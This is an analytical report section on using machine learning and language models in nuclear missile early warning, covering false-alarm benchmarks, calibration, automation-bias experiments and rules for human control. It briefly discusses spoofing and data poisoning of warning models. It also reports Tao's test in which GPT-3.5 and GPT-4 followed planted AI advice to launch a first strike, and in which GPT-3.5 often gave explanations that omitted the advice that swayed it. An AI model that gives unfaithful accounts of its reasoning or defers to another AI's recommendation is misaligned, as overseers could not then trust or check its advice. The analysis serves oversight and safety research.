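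After training on the IRSTD-1K dataset, a network called DNANet found 91 per cent of targets in new images from that dataset, with 14 false-alarm pixels per million. On images from another dataset, NUDT, it found 85 per cent, with 121 false-alarm pixels per million. When trained on NUDT itself, DNANet produced only 12 per million on NUDT images, so those images were not unusually difficult. All 14 networks trained on IRSTD-1K found fewer targets and produced more false-alarm pixels on NUDT than on IRSTD-1K.

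Models do not always perform worse on unfamiliar images. On the third dataset, SIRST, DNANet found 96 per cent of targets with only 4 false-alarm pixels per million. Pang and colleagues suggest that IRSTD-1K has similar sky backgrounds to SIRST and adds harder scenes with woods and buildings. If so, a warning model would perform better in new conditions after training on the most difficult backgrounds, such as sunlit cloud seen at a shallow angle.

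Better design can recover some of the loss. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, trained networks on two of these datasets and tested them on the third. They found that the datasets differed mainly in phase, the part of an image's frequency pattern that records where its features lie. They modified an existing network, MSHNet, to rely less on the phase patterns of any one dataset, and compared the modified version with the original and with older methods that use hand-written rules. The table gives some of their results on IRSTD-1K, which none of the networks had trained on.

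| Method | Targets found | False-alarm pixels per million |
|---|---|---|
| RLCM, hand-written rules (2018) | 65% | 54 |
| TLLCM, hand-written rules (2019) | 82% | 213 |
| MSHNet, neural network (2024) | 87% | 112 |
| MSHNet as modified by Fu and colleagues (2026) | 90% | 42 |

In the small images Fu and colleagues used, the modification reduced the false-alarm area from about seven pixels per image to about three. On all three datasets, the modified network found more targets than any of the six hand-written methods and produced fewer false-alarm pixels. This is good evidence that learned detectors can outperform older ones even on unfamiliar images. But Fu and colleagues were testing their own design. The unmodified MSHNet also produced twice as many false-alarm pixels as RLCM, so replacing rules with a neural network does not guarantee fewer false alarms.

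There is less public evidence on classifying tracks. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) describes earlier work by Bartusiak and colleagues on telling hypersonic glide vehicles from ballistic re-entry vehicles by segments of their paths. It also describes a network trained on simulated flights to predict the paths of hypersonic vehicles. A good result on simulated flights shows that the network has learned how vehicles move in the simulator, which may not match how a foreign missile moves.

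The best-known figure is still the 80 per cent cut in false tracks from Northrop Grumman's study. In the worked example, that cut would raise the chance that a single alarm is real from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. The study reportedly lost no real events. If its 100,000 tracks had the Space Force's usual ratio of 1,200 false alarms per real event, about 83 were real. Finding all 83 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 3.6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

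### How far public benchmarks apply

These image tests cannot predict the false-alarm rate of a classified warning system. They treat each image separately, whereas warning software links many detections into a track, so a false-alarm pixel need not lead to a false alarm at NORAD. The military also has decades of records from its own sensors, while the three public datasets contain fewer than 3,000 images in total.

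Video benchmarks are closer to the real task but partly artificial. According to *FeedbackSTS-Det* (2026), one widely used set of 91,022 images combines real satellite imagery with simulated satellite motion, and another adds synthetic noise to real infrared images. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a survey of 30 years of research, argues against seeking a single best method because different methods suit different environments. A high rank on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well a method would work on a sensor that monitors the whole Earth from above.

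The benchmarks are more useful as a warning about testing. Pang and colleagues found that scores on familiar data can greatly overstate performance on unfamiliar data, and a military developer's tests could have the same flaw. If Northrop Grumman tested its software on tracks from the same satellites, years and missile types as its training data, the 80 per cent figure may not hold for a new missile or satellite.

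### Confidence scores

A classifier usually attaches a confidence score to its answer. The scores are well calibrated if they match how often the classifier is right. For example, about 90 per cent of the tracks it labels as missiles with a score of 0.9 should be missiles. An officer with minutes to act may rely on the score more than on anything else on the screen.

A classifier's score can be badly misleading if the base rate of real tracks is much lower in service than in training. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of real and false tracks, and it correctly learns to give a certain kind of track a 99 per cent chance of being real. In service there are 1,200 false tracks for every real one. The odds that the same kind of track is real fall from 99 to 1 to 99 to 1,200, which is a chance of about 8 per cent. Engineers can correct for this if they know the ratio in service,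 but the ratio may change in a war or a crisis, when the score matters most.

Neural networks also tend to be too confident. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) used nuScenes, a dataset of driving scenes, to test software that locates objects in three dimensions. The software's uncorrected confidence scores were too high, and averaging several separately trained networks, a common remedy, also gave scores that were too high. Adjusting the scores after training reduced the overconfidence on data similar to the training data.

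This adjustment is less reliable on unfamiliar data. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) reports that on data unlike the training set, the original uncertainty estimates were better than the adjusted ones, because the adjustment had been fitted to familiar cases. An earlier study by Ovadia and colleagues, cited in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), found that several popular ways of estimating uncertainty became much less well calibrated when the data changed. Radar detectors also tend to become overconfident when echoes differ from those in training, and may assign high confidence to the wrong class, according to *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026).

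The radar paper also explains why operators may not notice. Nobody immediately knows which detections are correct in service, so engineers may estimate a detector's accuracy from its own confidence scores. This works only if a given score means the same thing in service as in training. If a change in background clutter makes the detector overconfident, the accuracy estimate will also be too high.

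Some past tracks have no certain label to calibrate a model against. For example, investigators changed their minds about what caused the alarm of October 1979. A model trained with such a case labeled as definitely debris would learn to assign debris a higher probability than the evidence supports.

Conventional systems can also be overconfident. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) recounts Petrov's statement that the Soviet system reported its 1983 false alarm with the "highest" confidence. A well-calibrated model would improve on that, but the studies of changed data suggest that calibration is hardest to maintain in the unusual conditions that produce false alarms.

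### Deliberate deception

An adversary could also cause errors deliberately, either by spoofing (feeding a working model false or misleading inputs) or by data poisoning (corrupting the examples it learns from). Hruby and Miller warn that poisoning is often hard to detect until the model makes a mistake. They also suggest that a third party could send fake signals of an incoming attack as a diversion.

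The calculation for two sensors does not apply to deception, because an adversary would try to fool both at once. Fooling both is hard if one requires a real source of heat and the other a real radar echo. It is easier if one model processes the data from both, since the adversary then needs to find only one weakness.

An adversary may be able to influence the training data without breaking into a computer. Much of an American model's training data on Russian missiles presumably comes from observing Russian tests. Russia could plan an attack that differed from its tests, for example in trajectory, so that the real missiles resembled the training data less closely. Countries already have reasons to conceal what their missiles can do, and older software based on observed tests had the same weakness. The danger is greater for a learned model because its developers may not know which features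 it relies on.

Deception could produce either a false alarm or a missed attack. A country planning a first strike would want its missiles to go unnoticed. A terrorist group, or a third country hoping to draw two rivals into a war, might gain from a false alarm. However, faking satellite and radar data at the same moment would be extremely difficult.

### False alarms against missed attacks

Any detector can give fewer false alarms if its operators accept more misses. In the worked example, a single sensor misses 1 per cent of attacks. Requiring two independent sensors to agree raises the miss rate to about 2 per cent, because a miss by either one prevents the alarm. Acting on an alarm from either sensor would miss only 1 attack in 10,000, but would give nearly twice as many false alarms as a single sensor.

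Fu and colleagues' results present a similar choice. With only one of their three changes, the network produced 39 false-alarm pixels per million and found 88 per cent of targets. With all three, it produced 42 and found 90 per cent. A developer who reported only false alarms would have chosen the first version, which missed more targets.

Waiting can also reduce both kinds of error, since each new image adds evidence. But it uses up decision time, and it helps less if the cause of the error persists, like a patch of sunlit cloud that looks the same in ten successive images. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which applies a Bayesian model to the lead-up to Pearl Harbor, argues that the timing of a warning should balance the risk of a false alert against that of a missed one, and allow for the time response plans need.

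The right balance between false alarms and missed attacks therefore depends on what a state plans to do with the warning. Both errors matter less if it intends to wait until an attack has landed before responding. Engineers cannot determine the right balance from the data, but they set one whenever they choose how heavily to penalize each kind of mistake in training.

### Errors of language models

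A language model that helped with attack assessment would make different errors, including invented details. If an officer asked whether a launch site had been used for tests, the model might describe a test last March that never took place. The officer could check the claim if the system linked it to a source and there was time to read it.

The model may also give different answers to the same question, because most systems choose partly at random among the likely next words. It might describe a launch as a probable test in one run and as a possible attack in the next. Engineers can remove much of this variation by making the model always choose the most likely word, but that would not make its answers more accurate.

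An officer who runs the model several times to see whether its answers agree may still miss such errors. Every run uses the same training and the same documents, so they may all repeat the same mistake.

Well-written text can also hide how uncertain its contents are. Suppose an assessment rests on three independent intelligence reports, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all three are right is about 51 per cent, but a paragraph that combines them into a single account of an adversary preparing to attack could sound much more certain. A human analyst can make the same mistake, but a commander can ask her how much she trusts each report. A language model's answer to that question may not reflect what led to its assessment.

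No one appears to have published a measurement of how often language models make these errors when they assess missile warnings. Results from general tests would be a poor substitute, because warning officers deal with rare events, secret documents and incomplete data.

### Older errors that machine learning could remove

The case for machine learning is that the older software also makes mistakes, and that learned models could prevent some of them. Learned models could also report uncertainty more fully than a single high, medium or low rating does. A display might show that the infrared data strongly suggest a rocket, that the radar could not yet have confirmed it, and that the track is unlike anything in the training data. The last item would be the most useful, because officers could use it to judge when to discount the model's other scores.

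Agahi suggests comparing infrared signatures to identify a missile, and the same method could also help show whether a launch is real. Hruby and Miller would compare a new signature with those of known launches from the same place. Sunlight on a cloud should not match them for long. The comparison would help less with a new missile or a launch from an unexpected place, and an officer should not treat the lack of a match as proof that a launch is harmless.

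Work on gas leaks shows how to combine learned models with physics. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) describes software that looks for plumes of methane and other gases in data from an instrument on the International Space Station. A machine-learning model proposes possible plumes, and a separate program scores each one by how well it fits the physics of light passing through the gas. The combination far outperformed machine learning alone, and in two years of data it found 157 methane sources that earlier work had missed.

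Finding methane is easier than detecting missiles, because the software can work after the data reach the ground and nobody is trying to deceive it. But pairing a neural network with a physical model could also suit missile warning. A physical model of a burning rocket is not trained on the neural network's examples, so the two are less likely to be wrong for the same reason. In the worked example, this adds a partly independent check as well as a better sensor.

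Machine learning could also help find faulty sensors, as Hruby and Miller propose. That would have done little to prevent the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 that escalated furthest, because the sensors were working correctly.

### Tests that would show a net gain

To show a net gain, new software would have to produce fewer false alarms than the old system while detecting at least as many missiles, and the errors of the two sensor types would have to remain independent. The simplest test is to run the old and new software on the same archive of raw sensor data. Developers should train the model only on data from before a certain date and test it on later data. They should use complete recordings, because tracks selected by the old software would leave out any launch it missed.

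They would also need to test the model on unfamiliar cases. They could withhold every launch of one missile type from training, or every recording from the weeks around an equinox, and then measure how far performance fell on the withheld data. They could also feed the system a realistic simulated attack, a corrupted missile count or a deliberate attempt at deception. They should measure the calibration of its confidence scores separately on familiar and unfamiliar data, because a single average could hide poor calibration on the unfamiliar data.

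Even a long record without errors is weak evidence of how rare a rare event is. To be 95 per cent confident that a sensor's false-alarm rate was no higher than 1 day in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. For two independent sensors with a joint rate of 1 day in a million, they would need about 8,200 years. Missed launches are easier to test. Detecting about 300 launches in a row would show with the same confidence that the miss rate was below 1 per cent for launches of the kinds tested.

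A government therefore cannot establish that two sensors are independent just by waiting to see whether they fail together. Engineers would have to show that the two models share no training data, labels or code that could cause a common error. They could then lower both detection thresholds in a test, so that false alarms became frequent enough to count, and measure how often both models gave one at the same time. A high rate of overlap would be a clear reason to reject the design, though the test could not prove that the rarer errors at normal thresholds were independent.

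Testing a language model would require archived cases with known outcomes. Testers could run each case many times with slightly different questions, check each of the model's factual claims against the documents, and record how often its conclusion changed. They could also plant one report that should change the assessment and see how often the model left it out.

If the software passed these tests, the military could run it alongside the existing system for several years without sending its output to the officers on duty, and investigate each case where the two gave different results. Most of that time would probably be calm, so testers would also need to replay data from past wars and crises.

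## Whether people can and do check what a warning system tells them

The case for a promise limited to the launch decision depends on people being able to reject a wrong assessment. The officers who caught the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 were checking conventional software, but experiments give some idea of how people treat advice from AI. Besides automation bias, researchers have found the opposite error, algorithm aversion, where people reject a machine's output even when they have good reason to think it is right.

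To show whether people check an AI system's advice, an experiment has to record whether the advice was right as well as how often people followed it. If it recorded only how often they followed it, someone who rejected everything would look careful.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military task, which tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and say whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. An adviser then gave an identification, and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether they called the adviser an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing,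 and whether its advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they could. How much they knew about AI made a moderate difference. With other factors held constant, the rate after AI advice was about 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with some, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people trust it too readily and that greater knowledge makes them more discriminating. People who had got every practice round right deferred to the AI 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

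These figures measure how much participants relied on advice, and relying on it was often sensible. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, participants identified only 53 per cent of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which a careful person could work out the right answer from the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent, counting all trials with AI advice, right or wrong. In trials with wrong advice,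 the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

Both groups also failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. This figure probably exaggerates the distrust, because the analysis seems to include nearly all the easier trials with AI advice, even those in which the cadet had already given the right answer. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and by design four in nine of those came with AI advice, which makes about 524 trials. The analysis covers 516. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have kept their answer because they were confident in it.

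The cadets are still the best evidence that military people can reject a wrong classification. They changed their answer nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, and it made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Military training may explain this, but the cadets also differed from the civilians in other ways. They did better during practice, getting 77 per cent right against the civilians' 52 per cent, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

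Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to missile warning. First, the cadets could see the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds, in which one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, because nobody could have verified the advice. An officer who receives only a classification and a score can't verify it either. Second, the experiment tested whether people act on bad advice, but not whether they fail to act because the system has stayed silent. In missile warning, failing to act could mean missing an attack.

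More reliable software may make people worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Warning operators now see far more false alarms than real events, so they get constant practice at doubting alarms. If a filter removed most of the false alarms, operators would get less of that practice, and the remaining false alarms would be the ones the software had failed to identify.

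### Officers who distrust the machine

Soldiers may also be too sceptical. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky describes experiments he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They tested a replica of a military AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants got more detail about the information behind the recommendation. Shereshevsky reports no sign of automation bias, but he warns against relying on a single study.

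This is strong evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends. But people who prefer human sources may still be unable to tell which of an AI's recommendations are wrong. More detail raised acceptance to the same level as for intelligence from human sources, which helps only if the detail also lets people see when a recommendation is bad.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of presenting AI advice and measured how well people told right advice from wrong. Written explanations produced no significant improvement, but people did much better when the AI asked them questions about the decision. A warning display could similarly show an officer a question, such as whether a second type of sensor has detected the missile. Answering it takes less time than reading an explanation of a neural network.

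Other research also finds distrust. A 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues, cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), found that people more often rely on AI too little than too much, although this depends heavily on the setting. Researchers for the Australian Army Research Centre put participants through realistic simulations of lethal decisions and recorded what they did. They concluded that people may sometimes give no weight to a decision-support system's output.

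There is less evidence on senior officers. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI systems for strategic decisions, varying each system's features. The officers expressed more trust in systems that served non-lethal purposes, were more precise, left some control to humans and came under international oversight. This suggests that officers would not trust every system equally, but the survey measured attitudes and did not test whether they could catch a mistake.

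An officer who distrusts a missile-warning AI is less likely to act on a false alarm but more likely to dismiss a warning of a real attack. A government that wanted to launch on warning would worry about both errors, so it could not simply train its officers to be suspicious.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

The experiment closest to nuclear warning comes from an undergraduate thesis that Tao summarizes in *AI-nuclear integration*. Tao put 113 people through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, participants had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. Some also received risk assessments that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, but Tao had written these to suit the experiment.

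After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators suggested little danger, but the supposed AI put the chance of attack at 67 per cent and recommended a first strike.

| What participants had seen before the final crisis | Share who launched |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI advice that had always seemed reasonable | 31.4% |
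| AI advice that had once been plainly wrong | 9.1% |

People who had never seen the AI fail were more than three times as likely to launch as people without the AI, even though they could read every indicator it had supposedly used. Seeing the AI fail once beforehand removed the effect. Training officers on a system's mistakes might therefore be an inexpensive safeguard, but Tao tested the lesson minutes after participants learned it, and an officer might need it years later.

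The groups were small, as the percentages match 11 launches among 35 people, 3 among 34 and 4 among 44. With only 35 people, the true launch rate for those who trusted the AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 48 per cent. Tao also had no group that received the same advice from a human expert, so perhaps people would defer to any confident adviser. Sixty-eight per cent of participants said they had no significant relevant expertise.

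Tao ran the same test on two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Without the AI advice, neither launched in the final crisis. With advice that had always seemed reasonable, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 cited the warning data in its explanation and did not mention the advice. Newer models may behave differently, but this result is a reason not to assume that a second AI can independently check the first, or that the second AI's stated reasons will reveal what influenced it.

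No experiment has reproduced a nuclear alert, and most participants in these studies were not warning officers. Tao gives reasons why the bias could be weaker or stronger in reality. Leaders might think harder when millions of lives are at stake, and may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they would be under more stress, the software might analyse thousands of indicators instead of 25, and officers might have worked with it for years without seeing it fail. Simulations in which AI models play the leaders do not settle this. Computer Weekly points out that one such study, from King's College, did not test how people use AI advice in nuclear decisions.

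### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Patriot's computer tracks objects on radar, classifies them by features such as speed and path, and either recommends firing or fires automatically. It did not use machine learning, but its crews had very little time to question a confident classification, a problem that also worries critics of AI in early warning.

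In March, a battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado returning to base. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and so a threat to the battery itself. The battery's crew saw a symbol for an incoming missile. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer with a code, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary. They fired, killing the Tornado's two crew members.

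The Ministry found several causes. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad, the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had focused on recognizing threats rather than false alarms. Less than two weeks after this incident, another misclassification led to the loss of an American F/A-18 and the death of its pilot.

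Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and worsened because of a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, similarly found in 2005 that the army had trained operators to trust the software, and it recommended giving them more involvement and control.

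The Patriot crew did make a check, so it would be unfair to blame the Tornado's loss on laziness. But the failed identification equipment gave a result consistent with the computer's mistake. The crew could not see the aircraft or consult a full air picture, and if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. A human was in the loop and had the authority to refuse, but had little information to justify refusing. The same could happen in missile warning, where a president facing a missile with a 15-minute flight would have about as much time as the Patriot crew had.

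An earlier accident shows the opposite error. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. A rule that people should override computers more often would not have made this accident less likely.

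The American strike of 28 February 2026 on a school in Minab, southern Iran, which killed more than 150 people, belongs in neither group. The United States has not disclosed whether it used AI in the strike, Arab News reports, so the strike cannot count as evidence of how people check AI output. Agahi nevertheless cites it as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence.

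### Whether faster analysis buys time to check

Chatham House and others hope that AI in early warning will give leaders more time, but Amoroso and colleagues call this an illusion. Even a very accurate system can be wrong on any one occasion, so someone has to check each warning. If the software is opaque, that person must also find out why it gave the warning, which could take as much time as the software saved, or more.

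The time gained is the processing time saved minus any extra time people need to check the result. Suppose software cut the warning teams' three minutes in Blair's timetable to one. If officers then took one minute and 45 seconds to examine the evidence, which is all the time Tao's participants had for 25 indicators, the gain would be 15 seconds. If they took three minutes, the president would have a minute less than before.

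This calculation is too harsh if officers would have spent the same time checking the older system. Conventional software also made rare, unpredictable mistakes, and in November 1979 officers needed up to six or eight minutes to resolve one. So the objection depends on whether the new output is harder to check than the old. A classifier that shows its infrared images beside its answer might not be, but a neural network that merges every sensor into one score, or a language model that writes a paragraph about an enemy's intentions, probably would be harder to check.

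Checking does not always delay the warning. Officers could report a possible attack at the fourth minute and keep checking the warning while others locate the president and the advisers. But if the warning proved false, someone would have to withdraw it after it had reached senior leaders, and bombers or command aircraft might already be moving.

Faster software cannot make the radar report arrive sooner, and that report is the evidence an officer most needs during an alert. The time it saves may be more useful on ordinary days. If Northrop Grumman's filter worked as well in service as in its study, operators would have about two tracks an hour to examine instead of nine, so they could spend much longer on each. This would help them in a crisis only if they used the time to practise on difficult cases and staffing was not cut instead.

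In conventional war, militaries have mainly used AI to act faster. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, said that processes that once took hours or days now took seconds with AI tools, according to Arab News. He added that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. In Gaza, anonymous Israeli sources quoted by Amoroso and colleagues said that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target. Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide is likely incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. On either account, commanders determined how much checking took place. If AI saved a nuclear command some minutes, it too would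 have to choose whether to spend them on checking.

### Who in the chain could catch an error

Three people might reject a false warning: the operator who watches the sensor data, the commander who assesses whether there is an attack, and the head of state. Each sees different information and can overrule only part of the result. The times below follow Blair's timetable for a 30-minute missile flight.

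| Person | What they see | What they can overrule | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor operator | Images and tracks that the software displays | The classification of a track | Minutes 1–4 |
| Assessing commander | Missile counts, types and impact points, other sites' reports, intelligence | The judgement that an attack is under way | Minutes 1–4, with corrections later |
| Head of state | A spoken briefing and a list of options | The response, but not the data behind it | Minutes 10–17 |

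The sensor operator is in much the same position as the West Point cadets because he can compare the software's answer with the image on his screen, as Soviet operators did in 1983 when they looked for a rocket plume. The cadets' results suggest that trained people catch most wrong classifications under those conditions. But an operator cannot question a track that a filter has removed. He also knows little about the wider situation, so he may be able to tell that an object is not a missile, but not whether a real missile is harmless.

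The commander can weigh the warning against other sites' reports and the political context, which, as Agahi notes, an AI system may lack. She is therefore best placed to judge whether a correctly detected launch is a test. Like the officers of 1979 and 1980, she can check a conclusion without understanding how the software reached it, as long as a radar site or another command post has its own data.

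An officer may also have personal reasons not to object to an AI system's advice. Amoroso and colleagues argue that an officer who overrides the system will take the blame if the override goes wrong, while one who accepts its advice can blame the system. They were writing about targeting in Gaza, but the pressure could be greater in missile warning, where a country might lose its capital if an officer dismissed a real attack. A commander who wants officers to challenge the software would have to protect those who turn out to be wrong.

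The head of state, who has the most authority, sees the least evidence. He can ask whether two types of sensor agree and how sure the officers are, but he has to trust their answers. The only check he can make without relying on those answers is to wait, as supporters of a change in launch posture propose. Tao's participants could read all 25 indicators, and nearly a third of those who had come to trust the AI still followed it. A head of state who heard only the conclusion would have less basis for questioning it, though he would also have advisers in the room.

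Three people reviewing a warning may not provide three independent checks. If the operator, commander and president each independently caught nine in ten false alarms, only 1 in 1,000 would get past all three. If the commander and president accepted whatever the operator passed on, 1 in 10 would. Petrov later told the BBC, as quoted by Arab News, that if he had sent the warning up, "nobody would have said a word against it". An AI assessment that all three read before forming their own view could also keep their checks from being independent, even if each had the formal right to disagree.

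## Whether control over analysis can be put into rules and verified

Defenders of the narrow promise say that nobody can usefully define human control over analysis or check whether a state has kept a promise to maintain it. These are separate claims, because officers in a warning centre may be able to follow a clear rule even if no foreign government could confirm that they do.

### Six possible rules

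The six rules below are illustrations. Nobody appears to have proposed them in exactly these words, but most resemble something that a researcher, official or government agency has asked for. The estimates of how much time each rule would take are based on Blair's timetable, which gives the warning teams about three minutes between the first detection and their report.

One rule would require a person to confirm each classification before it goes up the chain of command. Operators who can see the image could catch some cases in which software labels sunlit cloud or debris as a missile. On an ordinary day this would take little work, because the Space Force's 6,500 tracks a month come to about nine an hour. It would not work in a large attack. Ten operators working at once, each taking ten seconds per missile, would need more than three minutes to confirm 200 missiles. They would have to confirm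 the first few tracks and send on the rest unconfirmed. Lin makes a similar distinction between choosing targets in advance, when people can review the software's suggestions carefully, and choosing them in real time, when they cannot.

Requiring confirmation could also cause missed attacks. If the software missed 1 real missile in 100 and operators wrongly rejected 1 in 50 of those it detected, the share missed would rise from 1 to about 3 per cent. Operators could avoid this by passing on disputed tracks with both assessments attached. But they would not see a real missile that a filter had already removed. If Northrop Grumman's filter removed 5,200 tracks a month, operators could recheck one in ten, or about 17 a day. But if the filter wrongly removed one real event a month, they would need ten months on average to find one. Dumbacher, who wants launch confirmation to remain only partially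 automated, comes closest to proposing this rule.

Another rule would keep one path from the sensors to the command posts free of machine learning. It would protect against mistakes that learned models share because they trained on the same simulations or labels. If that path relied on radar, it would report too late for a missile with a 15-minute flight. A better choice might be to run older, rule-based software on the infrared data alongside the machine-learning software. Sunlight could still fool both programs, since they would share a sensor, but a flaw in the training data would affect only the machine-learning software.

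Running the two programs side by side would take almost no extra time. The number of missed attacks would depend on how officers used the results. Suppose the learned software detects 99 per cent of attacks and the older software 95 per cent. If officers acted only when both gave an alarm, and the two programs missed attacks independently, officers would miss about 6 per cent of attacks, compared with 1 per cent using the learned software alone. If they acted on an alarm from either program, they would miss very few attacks but would also get the older program's false alarms. They could accept an alarm from either program and report whether the other had also given one. Experts at the workshop that Saltini describes wanted something similar, and Lin's test of whether a system can keep working without its AI also supports a similar approach.

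A state could also require that raw sensor data remain visible to the officers who assess a warning. "Raw" would need a definition, because nobody can read a satellite's full data stream. It might mean the small patch of image around a hot spot and the separate radar track, sent by a route that bypasses the fused display. This would expose errors that arise after the sensors, as in June 1980, when Strategic Air Command and NORAD found that the sensors had detected nothing. It would not help if false data entered at the sensors. Lin points out that a realistic exercise would supply all the sensor data expected in a real attack, so someone would have to look beyond the sensors to recognize the data as false.

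Looking at images for half a minute would use a sixth of the warning teams' time. Less obviously, it might also cause them to miss attacks. A learned detector is useful partly because it can find launches too dim for a person to notice. An officer who looked at the image, saw nothing and dismissed the alarm would lose that benefit. He would need to know that an empty-looking image is weak evidence against a dim launch. Strategic Air Command's instructions to its duty officer after the 1980 alerts are an American precedent for the rule.

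Another rule could require a label on each output showing its source and uncertainty. In November 1979, a label that stayed attached to the simulated data could have shown every command post that it came from an exercise. Labels could also show an officer that two reports rely on the same satellite, so that she does not count them as independent. Software could attach the labels almost instantly. The main risk is that officers would ignore anything with a low confidence score, including a real missile of an unfamiliar type. The Defense Innovation Unit already asks for confidence scores and a record of where data came from, and Dumbacher wants officials to track the origin of what they read. This rule is therefore the closest to current practice, though it would also have to require that the scores be accurate.

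A ban on language models writing the attack assessment would keep their invented details and misplaced confidence out of it. Shanahan's view that language models are too brittle for nuclear intelligence analysis would support such a ban. Su and colleagues report similar doubts about whether these models can give sound advice in fast, high-pressure situations, and cite studies and war games in which they contributed to escalation. The ban would cause little delay in a sudden attack, because the warning teams' first report in Blair's timetable is only a level of confidence (none, medium or high). Doing without language models would be harder in strategic warning, where analysts may have a week of reports to summarize. An officer could also get round the ban by copying a model's summary into his own assessment.

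The last rule would require developers to test each new version of the software on replayed false alarms. They could feed it the simulated attack of 1979, the corrupted missile counts of 1980 or sunlight reflected from high cloud, and see whether it gave a false warning. Testing would take no time during an alert, though it would delay new software. Developers would also have to replay real launches, because a program that dismissed everything would pass a test of false alarms alone. There are only about ten well-known serious cases, so developers might tune the software to pass those tests. The testers would therefore need to vary the details and keep some cases secret.

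Admiral Correll's promise of end-to-end testing is close to this, although he did not mention old false alarms. Even good tests would leave some doubt because, as Shanahan writes in an article for the Arms Control Association, no current model or simulation can reproduce the whole of nuclear command during a real crisis. He therefore calls exercises and war games "crucial, yet insufficient".

These rules show that a state can define control over particular steps without settling what "critical to informing" means. Most of them apply to any software. Only the path without machine learning and the ban on language models require defining the technology, and an engineer could write a workable definition for one system more easily than diplomats could for all systems. But several of the rules would do harm if officers applied them rigidly, so a government would have to write exceptions for a large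 attack or a short flight time. A rival could reasonably wonder how often officers would use the exceptions.

### Proposals for putting control into practice

Lin offers five principles for deciding where to use AI. He thinks humans remain the most important part of nuclear command, and that the risks of AI depend on a country's forces and doctrine. He considers international limits on AI unlikely because they would be hard to verify, but thinks each country can reduce the risks of its own systems. He also thinks AI can sometimes strengthen human control, for example by recognizing authorized staff from the way they walk before they get access to a weapon.

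To show why a promise of a human "in the loop" is too vague, Lin imagines a fully automated chain from sensor data to a high-confidence recommendation to a national leader. The leader would technically be in the loop but would have no other information to base a decision on. This arrangement would satisfy a promise that a human will decide whether to launch, but it would break a rule that kept direct sensor data visible to officers.

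Lin's principles leave much to judgement. He says officials cannot measure his six conditions for a less risky use of AI on a common scale, so two officials could apply them to the same false-track filter and disagree.

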